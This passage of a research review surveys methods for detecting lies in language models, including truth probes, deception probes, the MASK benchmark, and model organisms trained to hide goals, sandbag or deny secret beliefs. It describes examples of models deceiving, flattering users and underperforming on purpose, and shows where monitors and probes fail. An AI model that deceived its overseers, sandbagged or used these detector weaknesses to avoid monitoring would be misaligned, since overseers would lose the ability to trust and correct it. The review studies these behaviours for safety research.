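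Keeping the earlier text matters in the first test because a model may learn something from a conversation, for example that a shop has closed, and would lose that information in a new one. A belief based on that evidence would then look like a role that had ended.

The scripted argument in Lampinen and colleagues' experiment comes close to the second test, and its result favours a changed speaker. The test with brackets is an example of the third, and most of the probes failed it. The other two tests matter most for character training. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the character's system prompt in place when they challenged the model, so it may have defended 62% of the claims because it had learned to stay in character. They also found that it denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, possibly for the same reason. Repeating both experiments without the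 prompt would help to show whether staying in character explains the results.

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) give stronger evidence of changed belief. They trained versions of Qwen3-32B on more than 12,000 invented documents each, such as news articles and research papers. Depending on the version, the documents described most users of AI assistants as helping others, exploiting others, advancing their own careers or simply completing tasks. A statement probe trained on the original model, using sentences about cities and Spanish words, scored the account each version was trained on higher than the competing accounts. The result held when Kumar and colleagues negated the claims.

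The models' behaviour changed accordingly, even though the prompt gave them no role. The version that had read about exploitative users saw bad intentions in 78% of ordinary requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. It also sent users less money in a trust game than the version that had read about helpful users. The versions still described users differently when a system message told them that their training had included false information. Limiting how far their activations could drift from those of the usual assistant character left most of the differences in belief and trust intact, which is evidence against the explanation that the models had taken on a different character. The probe was still scoring given sentences, so these results don't show how it would score the same claims in the models' own replies.

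## How can anyone know that a model believed the opposite of what it said?

To test how well a detector catches lies, researchers need to know what the model believed, because a false answer may be an honest mistake. Mislabeling the belief can make the detector look better or worse than it is.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that labelling beliefs is circular. Anyone who shows that a model believed the opposite of what it said has already detected the lie, by some method other than the one under test. A test set can therefore include only lies that at least one method can expose. If the most dangerous lies are those that no current method exposes, detectors may look better in tests than they are.

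Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept any of three grounds for attributing a belief to a model:

- *evidence in the context*, such as the output of a tool that states the fact;
- *a neutral answer*, which the model gives once the researcher removes the pressure to lie;
- *training* on which the model could not have done well without learning the fact.

The first ground gives the safest labels, because a researcher can check them using the transcript alone. But a monitor that only reads text can catch those lies too. Probes would be most useful for lies that can't be detected from the text, and a researcher needs one of the other two grounds to label those.

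### Asking with and without pressure

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal et al., 2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns one proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to misstate it, and three neutral prompts ask about it directly. Yes-or-no propositions also come with two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the value given in each response, and a program compares the values.

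The true poverty rate was 11.4%. The answers in this table are invented.

| Neutral answers | Answer under pressure | Is the belief accurate? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4%, 11.4%, 11.4% | 4% | yes | lie |
| 9%, 9%, 9% | 9% | no | honest |
| 9%, 9%, 9% | 11.4% | no | lie |
| 11.4%, 9%, 15% | 4% | no consistent belief | not counted as a lie |

The third row shows that a lie can be true, if the model believes something else.

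Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic labels agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. If the hand labels are right, a perfect detector would appear to be wrong on about one example in seven. Smith and colleagues also found that MASK checks only one proposition per example. In one example, a visitor asks whether a church's staff know of any rodents there. The model admitted that they did, but invented a pest-control company and claimed that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK labels this answer honest. Such errors matter more for grading a detector on individual answers than for comparing how often different models lie, which is what MASK is for.

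*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that one of MASK's six prompt types has no neutral questions because the system prompt supplies the facts. For these prompts, the label is reliable only if the model accepted those facts as true.

Asking a model the same question more times reduces the chance of mistaking a guess for a belief. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a multiple-choice question only if a model gave the same answer in all ten neutral attempts. If the model picks an answer with probability $p$ each time, it gives that answer all ten times with probability $p^{10}$. For $p=0.7$, this is about 3%, compared with 34% for three attempts.

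But repetition can't show that the model kept its belief under pressure. In this experiment the pressure was a hint, such as an answer key, that pointed to a different option. The model may have sincerely accepted the hint, as it might accept an expert's opinion. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly avoid this problem by applying their probes to a later question, whether the model would have given the same answer without the key. Replying "yes" would be false even if the model had sincerely accepted the key, but it would be a lie only if the model can tell what it would have answered without it.

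The reference answers can be wrong as well. The Harm Pressure test labels a model's answer as a lie if the model answered correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly when the user said the right answer would help make a bioweapon. Cooney and colleagues had a model without safety refusals review the transcripts from Llama 3.3 70B. It disputed the reference answer in 13% of the transcripts labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. The reviewing model can make mistakes too, but Cooney and colleagues found a similarly high error rate when they spot-checked the underlying questions themselves. In Anthropic's separate version of the data, however, an automatic check flagged only one label as outright wrong.

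### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith and colleagues argue that even a reliable neutral answer may be weak evidence of what the model believed when it supposedly lied, because the falsehood may be a reflex. A dog that wants to play may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet because whining has worked before. It need not have any idea what its owner believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may likewise have learned to connect the name with certain outputs, without representing those outputs as false. Training might even have taught it that the right answer is different for Alice. Smith and colleagues suggest varying the situation to test for this. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who has plainly stopped believing it, for example, the whining is probably a habit.

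The model may instead be writing fiction. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer described its own rigid posture and calm expression, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect to see MASK's system prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly said no. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini often said it was an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have made the models suspicious.

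Reciting a line doesn't commit a speaker to it, and models' judgments of other speakers seem to reflect this. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." With reasoning turned on, the models accepted these sentences 53 percentage points more often when the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet. This doesn't show whether a model treats the lines it produces while playing a role as recitation.

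The prompt may also change what the model believes. When a system prompt identified Gemini as Qwen, a model from another company, Gemini usually kept that identity even after the user wrote "You can stop roleplaying now." When the prompt came from MASK or read "Pretend you are Qwen", the same request nearly always made Gemini identify as Gemini again. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt had changed Gemini's belief about itself. If so, its claim to be Qwen was not a lie. But a prompt that never mentions pretending gives the model no role to stop playing, so Gemini may just have kept following its instructions.

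Ren and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They excluded obvious fiction and placeholder names such as "ABC Company" because these make a prompt look like a test. They also excluded claims of "new evidence", which might change the model's belief. Gemini's reaction to the finished prompts suggests that some still looked like tests.

One reply to Smith and colleagues is to look only for statements that the model believes to be false, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do, rather than for an intention to deceive. Then there is no need to decide whether a falsehood was strategic. It doesn't help with reflexes or changed beliefs, because in both cases the model may not represent its statement as false.

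Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying agents, since an agent's actions can contradict its words. They also propose a test that needs no labels for what the players believe. Two equally capable players compete in a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector must be useful. The researchers would have to vary the games, because the detector might otherwise learn to recognise the role that usually lies.

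### Models trained to keep a secret

The third ground for attributing a belief to a model is its training. Many tests of lie detectors use model organisms trained to hide something. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models, all with publicly available weights, to see what evidence their creators had given that the models held the hidden belief.

| Family | What the models do | Evidence of belief |
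|---|---|---|
| Password Lock | perform badly unless the prompt contains a password | only the behaviour itself |
| Sandbagging Auditing Games | imitate a weaker model unless given a password | only the behaviour itself |
| AuditBench | show one of 14 hidden behaviours and deny it | only the behaviour itself |
| Taboo | give hints about a secret word but never say it | the hints fit a word that never appeared in training |
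| Secret Side Constraint | follow an encoded instruction but deny that they can read it | they follow the instruction although its decoded form never appeared in training |
| Soft Trigger | do badly when the prompt contains a certain kind of phrase | new phrases of the same kind also work |
| Gender Secret | assume that the user is a man, or a woman, and deny it | the assumption affects tasks that never ask about gender |

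Cooney and colleagues consider only the last kind of evidence fairly strong. In the three families above it, the models may have learned a general pattern without representing any secret. The researchers who built the sandbagging games doubted that their models thought of themselves as sandbagging (underperforming on purpose).

Many of these organisms were built on Llama 3.3 70B, whose statements about itself are unreliable. Without any special training, it claimed to have a hidden objective, and it falsely confessed on four of 22 questions about such matters. On questions about four of the AuditBench behaviours, it falsely confessed 17.5% to 20% of the time, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. Researchers therefore can't use its confessions to establish what it believes, and it may be unable to detect a secret that training has given it.

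Cooney and colleagues trained their own 13 model organisms, covering seven hidden behaviours, on two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. For each behaviour, they wrote a system prompt describing the secret and how to deny it, and collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions. Another model lightly edited these responses. Cooney and colleagues then trained the original model on them, including the reasoning, without the system prompt. In one example, a user asks whether the model believes the user is male or female. The model reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then answers that it has no information about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues kept a denial as a lie only if the reasoning showed the belief this clearly.

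Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models but describe two drawbacks. A lie gets the label "honest" if the model doesn't write down its intention to lie. And since every response labelled as a lie comes with text about deceiving someone, a detector could score well by recognising that text. The reasoning is also weaker evidence than usual in these model organisms, because they were trained to write it.

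Cooney and colleagues therefore added tasks that require a model to use the belief without asking about it. For example, to translate "I was very pleased" into French, a model must choose between "content" for a man and "contente" for a woman. On such tasks, the Gender Secret organisms acted on the trained gender in 60% of cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. An earlier organism, trained to believe that the user is a woman, still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. Another organism deliberately fails at maths in English but not in other languages. When given disguised maths problems, such as a puzzle from a hedge-fund interview, it reasoned about underperforming in 94% of cases.

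These tasks only make the secret relevant, so a model that believed it might not use it every time. Cooney and colleagues report such tasks for gender and maths, which account for six of the 13 organisms. For the other seven, the only evidence of belief is the reasoning.

### Four detectors on prompted and trained lies

For comparison, Cooney and colleagues prompted 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, to lie about trivia. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, and used 64 different prompts to induce lies. They tested four detectors, none of which is a statement probe:

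- *The contrast probe* is a deception probe of the kind that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built, trained on facts placed after instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- *The follow-up probe* reads the model's answer to "Did you lie in the last message?"
- *The unrelated-questions classifier* asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the supposed lie, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
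- *The reasoning judge*, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the model's reasoning and its answer, but not the system prompt.

Cooney and colleagues trained a new follow-up probe by asking each model which country a famous city is in. The system prompt told the model to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. The probe reads the activation at the "yes" or "no" that answers the follow-up question. Models that were honest and models that lied and then denied it both answer "no", so the probe can't succeed by reading that word alone. Changing the follow-up question to "Were you being honest?" or "Was the answer truthful?" lowered the median balanced accuracy slightly, from 0.82 to 0.79.

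Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it doesn't flag, so a detector that flags nothing scores 0.5. For prompted lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The table compares median results for the trained organisms with those for prompted lies by the models the organisms were built on.

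| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes rank trained lies equally well, with an AUROC of 0.75, so the follow-up probe's higher balanced accuracy must come largely from its threshold. Cooney and colleagues set every threshold in this table to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, and the contrast probe's threshold was nearly useless on the trained organisms.

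They also found that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' published code computed the threshold differently from how their paper described it. The code pooled the scores of individual tokens instead of first averaging them over each response. Correcting this lowered the share of deceptive responses caught in one role-playing test from 96% to 73.2%.

To find out why performance fell, Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen model the Gender Secret instructions in a system prompt. The contrast probe and the unrelated questions were still close to chance, so both methods fail on this kind of lie even without training. The follow-up probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline. But the system prompt also states the user's gender. Training may leave the model with a weaker belief about the user's gender than the prompt does, in which case some of the decline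 would be due to the labels, not the probe.

The reasoning judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms, by far the best result. Part of this advantage comes from how the lies were selected. Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the model's reasoning revealed its belief, and the judge reads that same reasoning. Suppose a model tells 100 lies and reveals its belief in its reasoning for 60 of them, and a judge catches exactly those 60. The judge's recall is 60%, but it rises to 100% if the researchers discard the other 40 lies before the test. On prompted lies by four older models that don't write out their reasoning, the judge's balanced accuracy was only 0.52 to 0.60.

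Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help auditors alongside other methods.

### Is the detector wrong, or the label?

Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested larger probes on seven of these organisms and one of their own. They asked each model about its own hidden goal, which it falsely denied having, and about goals it didn't have, which it truthfully denied. They then ran the probes on a prefilled answer to "Did you respond truthfully?" The probes' AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight organisms, just above 0.80 for the two with a gender secret, and 0.63 for the one that fails at maths.

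In that last case, Hollinsworth and colleagues attribute the result to the label, arguing that the model may not believe it has the hidden goal when it denies having it. After they put an example of the deliberate failure into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They also checked their interpretation with activation oracles, models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

They may be right, but a probe could never fail if every low score counted as evidence that the belief was missing. Adding the example also changes the test, because the conversation then contains evidence against the denial, which makes the lie one of the easier kind. Hollinsworth and colleagues had kept only lies in which a monitor saw signs of the goal in the model's reasoning. They removed that reasoning before applying the probe, but it suggested a belief that the probe didn't find.

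Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model organism recommends Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, to business customers and denies doing so, but behaves normally with users of the free service. A single line of the system prompt identifies the type of user. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that doesn't believe it has the goal of promoting Bird Labs. If so, the same denial is a lie in one conversation and honest in the other, so a researcher can't assume that a belief label from one applies to the other.

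### Different questions, different beliefs

The belief a researcher measures can depend on how they ask, even when the model isn't lying. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. They then compared the probabilities each model gave to the true and false capitals at the end of a simple sentence. On average, the models gave the false capital a higher probability in 95.8% to 100% of cases.

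Tian and Rizoiu also had the models play a guessing game. Each board showed eight cities. The model never saw the board, but answered seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" A fixed rule then picked the city that best fit the answers. It picked the false capital only 2.7% to 21.3% of the time, 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than for models trained on true statements.

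The rule corrects any single wrong answer, which makes the false capital harder to reach. But the gap existed before the rule applied. On individual questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest model favoured the false capital's group on 42% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% after truthful training.

If one of these models told a user that the capital of France is Paris, the answer would be a lie by the first test, since the model prefers "Berlin" when asked directly, but it would usually be honest by the second. The first test closely resembles the training sentences, so it may mostly measure how likely the model finds familiar wording. The game uses the fact in a new way, but a model can also fail it because it handles lists of cities badly, whatever it believes.

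A further experiment shows how much this second problem can matter. Tian and Rizoiu retrained some of the misled models on the true capitals until they preferred the right one in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. In the game, these models picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, slightly below chance, while models that had never learned the false capitals scored 88.4% after the same retraining. The misled models' answers about groups of cities had become almost random. They chose the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so they had not kept their false belief.

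A researcher can also miss a belief by testing for the wrong part of it. Tian and Rizoiu trained models on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–2020 bushfires. Police had actually taken various kinds of legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. When asked to write about the fires, the models claimed in 15 of 36 answers that people had been arrested for arson, compared with one of 36 after neutral training. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183, so a researcher who searched for that number would have missed the false claim in the other eight.

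## Does a probe trained on statements detect lies?

When a model is truthful, what it says matches what is true, so a probe trained on truthful conversations may learn to detect either one. We can tell which one it learned only when the model lies. Suppose a shop's chatbot has been told whether the shop opens on Sundays, and a customer asks. Two probes read the activation just before the chatbot answers. The fact probe detects whether the shop opens on Sundays, and the answer probe detects whether the chatbot is about to say "yes".

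| The model is | Does the shop open? | The model's answer | Fact probe | Answer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest | yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| honest | no | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| lying | yes | no | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| lying | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Tests on the honest rows cannot distinguish these probes. On the lying rows, the fact probe still ranks the open shop above the closed one, so its AUROC for the fact is 1. The answer probe reverses that ranking and has an AUROC of 0. A monitor could catch both lies by comparing the fact probe's score with what the model said. The same comparison with the answer probe would miss every lie, because its score always matches what the model said.

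A statement probe reads a finished sentence instead of an upcoming answer, but its training data have a similar ambiguity. The true sentence is also the one that complies with a request such as "Please tell me a fact", whereas the false sentence complies with an instruction to lie.

### The layers where the ranking reverses

In Jayabahu's game, which has the same structure as the table, a model should tell allies a secret bit and mislead rivals about it. With rivals, the required answer is the opposite of the true bit, so a probe's AUROCs for the two must add up to 1. The probe trained on allies scored 0.006 for the true bit with rivals, so it scored 0.994 for the required answer.

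Jayabahu trained a separate probe at each layer and found that the reversal appears in the later layers. In three training runs of a 42-layer Gemma model, the probes trained on allies still ranked the true bit correctly at layer 16. In one run, the AUROC then fell to 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27, and was zero from layer 29 onwards. In the other two, it had started to fall by layer 24. In a 32-layer Llama model, the AUROC was 1.000 only at layers 10 to 13, and it was zero by layer 18. This suggests that the middle layers mainly represent the fact, while the later ones increasingly represent the answer the model is about to give.

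Two models that learned the game badly support this explanation. They gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so their upcoming answer contained no information about it. The probes trained on allies did not reverse on these models, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 at the last layer. But Jayabahu found no simple rule that predicts reversal from behaviour. The probe for a Mistral model that lied to rivals every time still had an AUROC of 0.970, although that model answered allies truthfully only 53% of the time.

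The prompt states the bit, so a probe might only be reading a stored copy. In another version, the model had to work out the bit, for example from which of two queues was longer. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, as expected if it read the result of a computation. In a repeat of this experiment, the probe trained only on allies fell to 0.374 at layer 40. The reversal was weaker than before, but this model lied to rivals only about 55% of the time.

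Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, had already found that probes work better on middle layers. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob", and probes on the middle layers usually still indicated the right answer. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between prompts that led to truthful answers and prompts that led to untruthful ones, and 75% on questions harder than those used in training. The result shows that the right answer remained readable, but not that the models were deceiving anyone, because they may have learned a rule about the name without representing their answers as lies.

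Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, asked two models whether statements were true, instructing them to answer honestly, to answer deceptively, or simply to answer. Their probes predicted the model's "True" or "False" well under all three instructions, best at around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues take this as a sign that the middle layers still represent the truth and later layers switch the answer. But they trained separate probes for each instruction. If a model always reverses the truth, a probe can predict its answer either by reading the truth and flipping the sign or by reading the answer directly. Applying the probe trained on the honest prompts, unchanged, to the deceptive ones would distinguish the two.

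### Five kinds of truth, and lies that please the user

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests statement probes more broadly, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. Its training data cover five kinds of truth:

- *definitional*, such as the number of sides of a triangle;
- *empirical*, such as the boiling point of water;
- *logical*, such as what follows from "A implies B";
- *fictional*, such as whether Peter Pan can fly;
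- *ethical*, where the model's turn says that an action is or isn't wrong.

For the first four, the researchers prefilled true and false sentences after "Please tell me a fact". They trained logistic regression probes on layer 33 activations, averaged over each sentence. Probes trained on any one kind of truth worked well on the others. For instance, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes also transferred to most tests that use the model's own deceptive responses, which cover insider trading, deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) and lying in a role.

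The probes failed on two other tests, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In the sycophancy test, the model answers a science or maths question, then sees it again with a biography of a user who has relevant expertise and prefers a particular option. The response counts as a lie if the model abandons its original answer for the user's, and as honest if the user prefers the model's original answer and the model repeats it.

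In the other test, true and false sentences follow a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. Since the user expects falsehoods, the study counts the *true* sentences as lies. This reversal changes what the AUROC means. The table shows what two idealised probes would score with the study's labels, assuming for the sycophancy test that the model's original answers were right.

| Test | Probe for literal truth | Probe for what the prompt calls for | Actual statement probes |
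|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary facts | 1 | 1 | high |
| Sycophancy | 1 | 0.5 | about 0.55 |
| Request for falsehoods | 0 | 1 | about 0.55 |

The sycophancy result looks like what a probe for what the prompt calls for would give, since the model agrees with the user in both the honest and dishonest cases. The last row fits neither idealised probe. Its scores may mix the two properties, or the request may have disrupted whatever the probe normally measures. In the bracket test in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, where the wrong answer obeys a formatting instruction, the scores of statement probes tracked the instruction much more strongly.

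Some of the sycophantic answers may have been sincere. The user claims a doctorate and a job at a leading institution, and an unsure model might reasonably believe them. Llama changed its answer in only 8.5% of cases, and did so less often when it had been confident. The researchers got similar results when they kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, but the user could have persuaded the model that a correct answer was wrong. They could check by asking the model afterwards, without the user present, which answer is right. Tran's similar check on a small Qwen model suggested that it more often deferred to the user without being persuaded.

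### What joint training recovers

The study's joint probe, trained on all the domains, also did well on these two hard tests. The researchers conclude that a general truth direction exists but that training on one domain fails to find it.

But the joint probe can't be detecting literal truth alone. It was trained to score true sentences as honest after "Please tell me a fact" and as dishonest after a request to be dishonest. A property like "this is what the speaker was asked to say" would fit both labels. A monitor built on such a probe might miss a falsehood that a system prompt required, which is one of the cases it should catch. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* uses the opposite labels for such cases, training its probe to score the right answer higher even when the prompt requires the wrong one. Both papers report that adding such examples makes a probe more general, but their labels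 train it to detect different properties.

To look for directions that generalize to different degrees, the researchers trained a probe on all the domains, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading. After removing several such directions, they trained probes on single domains. These probes still did well on their own domain but were close to chance on others.

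### Predicting where a probe will work

In this study, a probe's similarity to one trained on the target domain can predict how well the probe transfers to that domain, if the similarity measure accounts for how the activations vary. The study uses Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target examples. Accounting for this variation matters because Llama's activations have 8,192 components, but the variation in the study's data is concentrated in fewer than 200 dimensions.

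Across pairs of domains, the weighted similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in AUROC ($R^2=0.98$), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A probe trained on facts fails on sycophancy because its scores barely correlate with those of a probe that works. This result doesn't explain why the model represents facts and sycophancy so differently.

Whether a probe detects lies may depend partly on the training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth (all but ethical) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base versions of both the 70-billion and the 8-billion-parameter Llama. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. The researchers suggest that chat training moves sycophancy away from other falsehoods in activation space, and that this shift may help explain why chat models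 flatter users more. They didn't test whether reversing the shift would make a model less sycophantic. In two Qwen models, the drop appeared only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily, so it may depend partly on how they fitted the probe.

### Training on the instruction to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their deception probe on pairs that each contain one true fact, prefilled once after a request to pretend to be an honest person and once after a request to pretend to be a dishonest one. The probe has to predict which request preceded the fact. Because the fact is the same both times, the probe can't do this by detecting truth. They also left out the last five tokens of each fact. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), who follow the same recipe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that the probe then reads "The blue whale is the…", which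 does not yet make a claim.

The probe transferred well to responses that the model wrote itself. Natarajan and colleagues report an AUROC above 0.96 on tests of behaviour such as hiding an insider trade and underperforming on safety evaluations. The training pairs contained no instructions to do either, so this is better evidence of generalisation than success on more instructed lies would be.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a probe on short scenes in which a character has a reason to deceive someone. It had an AUROC of 0.819 on the in-character falsehoods in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, where the same persona prompt comes before true and false answers. The probe trained on instructions had an AUROC of 0.438 on the same test. They trained another probe on a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", answered once with "yes" and once with "no". They had to reverse this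 probe's sign from the intuitive one to make it work.

The paired instructions remove one ambiguity but create another, between "this model was told to deceive" and "this model is lying". Jayabahu works out how often these labels agree in situations where the deceptive instruction asks for a lie. If a model lies at rate $d_h$ after the honest instruction and $d_d$ after the deceptive one, and researchers use each instruction equally often, the agreement is

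$$\gamma=\tfrac12\big[(1-d_h)+d_d\big].$$

In Jayabahu's game, an 8-billion-parameter Llama lied 11.8% of the time when instructed to be honest and 68.8% of the time when instructed to deceive, so the instruction matched what the model did in about 78% of cases. A Gemma model obeyed every time, so its answers couldn't show whether a probe had learned to detect the instruction or the lie. When the training data consists of prefilled facts, it contains no lies.

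After each instruction, Jayabahu inserted responses unrelated to the secret bit. A probe still told the instructions apart, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when training and test examples could come from the same conversation, and of 0.66 to 0.95 when they shared neither conversations nor wording. In a further test, all the models received the deceptive instruction, but only some answers obeyed it. A lie detector should separate the answers that obeyed from those that didn't. Only two of the five wordings produced enough of both, and the probe's AUROCs on those two were 0.607 and 0.080. These experiments don't reproduce Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' setup, but they show that a probe can recognise an instruction to deceive without being able to recognise a lie.

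Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: their probe responds partly to whether a scenario has to do with deception. Such a probe would do well where lies and honest answers come from different scenarios, and poorly where they come from the same one. (It would also raise false alarms on role-play, as Gupta and colleagues found.)

### How far the deception probe carries over

Natarajan and colleagues rebuilt the probe for Gemma 2 9B, which is much smaller than the Llama 3.3 70B used in many of the other tests, and got mixed results. They also trained probes with 23 other pairs of instructions, most of them describing a particular type of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. The table compares the default instructions with the best of these pairs for each test.

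| Test | Default instructions | Best-matched instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Game in which the prompt tells the model to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that developers should choose a probe for the type of deception they are worried about. The right-hand column overstates the benefit because it shows whichever probe scored best on each test. Reversing the sign of the default probe would also achieve part of their largest gain, raising its AUROC on known facts from 0.374 to 0.626. When they chose a single probe in advance, using a small validation set, the average AUROC over ten tests rose only from 0.689 to 0.721.

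In a comparison of 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions accounted for 71% of the variation in AUROC, the choice of facts for 2.5%, and the layer for 2.7%. The comparison covered three layers, all in the middle or later part of the model, so the small effect of layer doesn't conflict with Jayabahu's finding that depth can matter a great deal.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) also tested deception probes, on a set of models that included some trained to underperform. The auditors didn't know which models these were. On a sandbagging model called Cedar, probe scores were high across many evaluations, even after the auditors accounted for which answers were wrong. On another, Oak, scores were no higher when the model was sandbagging than when it had received the password that restores its full ability.

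Even on Cedar, the probe may have detected a general condition of the model rather than individual lies. In noughts and crosses, the probe's scores were higher when Cedar played correctly than when Cedar blundered on purpose. Detecting such a condition might be enough to make an auditor suspicious of a model, but it wouldn't show which of the model's moves or answers were dishonest.

### Lies that nobody asked for

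A deployed model usually has no instruction to lie, so it matters whether a probe responds to spontaneous lies as it does to instructed ones. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares the two in Llama 3.1 70B. Every system prompt states a fact, and the user asks about it. In the instructed set, the prompt also tells the model to answer honestly, make something up or leave something out. In the spontaneous set, the prompt gives the model a motive to deceive but no instruction to. In one example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a broken guard has led to an injury, and reporting it would bring heavy fines. The user asks whether a guard failure caused any injuries.

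GPT-4.1 mini labelled the spontaneous responses as honest or deceptive. Luikham then trained deception probes on each set and tested them on both. These are results from layer 35:

| Training activations | Test activations | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed responses | Instructed responses | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous responses | Instructed responses | 0.980 | 0.999 |
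| Spontaneous responses | Spontaneous responses | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| End of the instructed prompts | Spontaneous responses | 0.893 | 0.918 |
| End of the spontaneous prompts | End of the spontaneous prompts | 0.530 | 0.604 |

Probes trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones almost perfectly, while transfer in the other direction was good but weaker. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that learns them also detects more obvious ones. Another possible reason is that the labels for the instructed set come straight from the instructions, so a probe trained on that set can succeed by recognising the instruction. Spontaneous prompts contain no such instruction, so a probe trained on the responses to them can't use this shortcut.

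The fourth row is surprising given this. That probe was trained only on the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so its label was just which instruction the model had received. It still did well on spontaneous responses, which suggests that being told to deceive and deceiving unprompted have something in common inside the model. However, Luikham picked this combination of positions because it scored best, so 0.918 is probably somewhat too high.

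The directions for the two sets also overlap. At layer 35, their cosine similarity over the response tokens was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. But when Luikham trained probes on instructed responses to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty, the probes correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. They correctly classified more than 99% of honest responses, largely because they also labelled many fabrications and omissions as honest.

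Luikham also added the directions to the activations while the model was answering. On the spontaneous prompts, the average fabrication score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 6 to 85 with the direction from instructed lies and to 46 with the one from spontaneous lies. Luikham concludes that instructed directions are better for steering, but the spontaneous direction was slightly better for omission on the same prompts. Steering worked best with directions from the last token of the prompt, where a probe could barely predict spontaneous deception. How well a direction detects deception therefore doesn't always match how strongly it influences the output, as Marks and Tegmark's experiments with logistic regression had already shown.

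Luikham also subtracted each direction while the model answered the few spontaneous prompts that had led to fabrication. Subtracting the instructed direction made 97% of these responses honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86% honest. Subtracting random directions made 35% honest, so even an arbitrary change was enough to stop many of the fabrications.

These probes were all trained on deceptive and honest responses. Luikham didn't test a probe trained on statements, though the spontaneous prompts would be a good test for one because each contains the relevant fact and includes no instruction to say something false.

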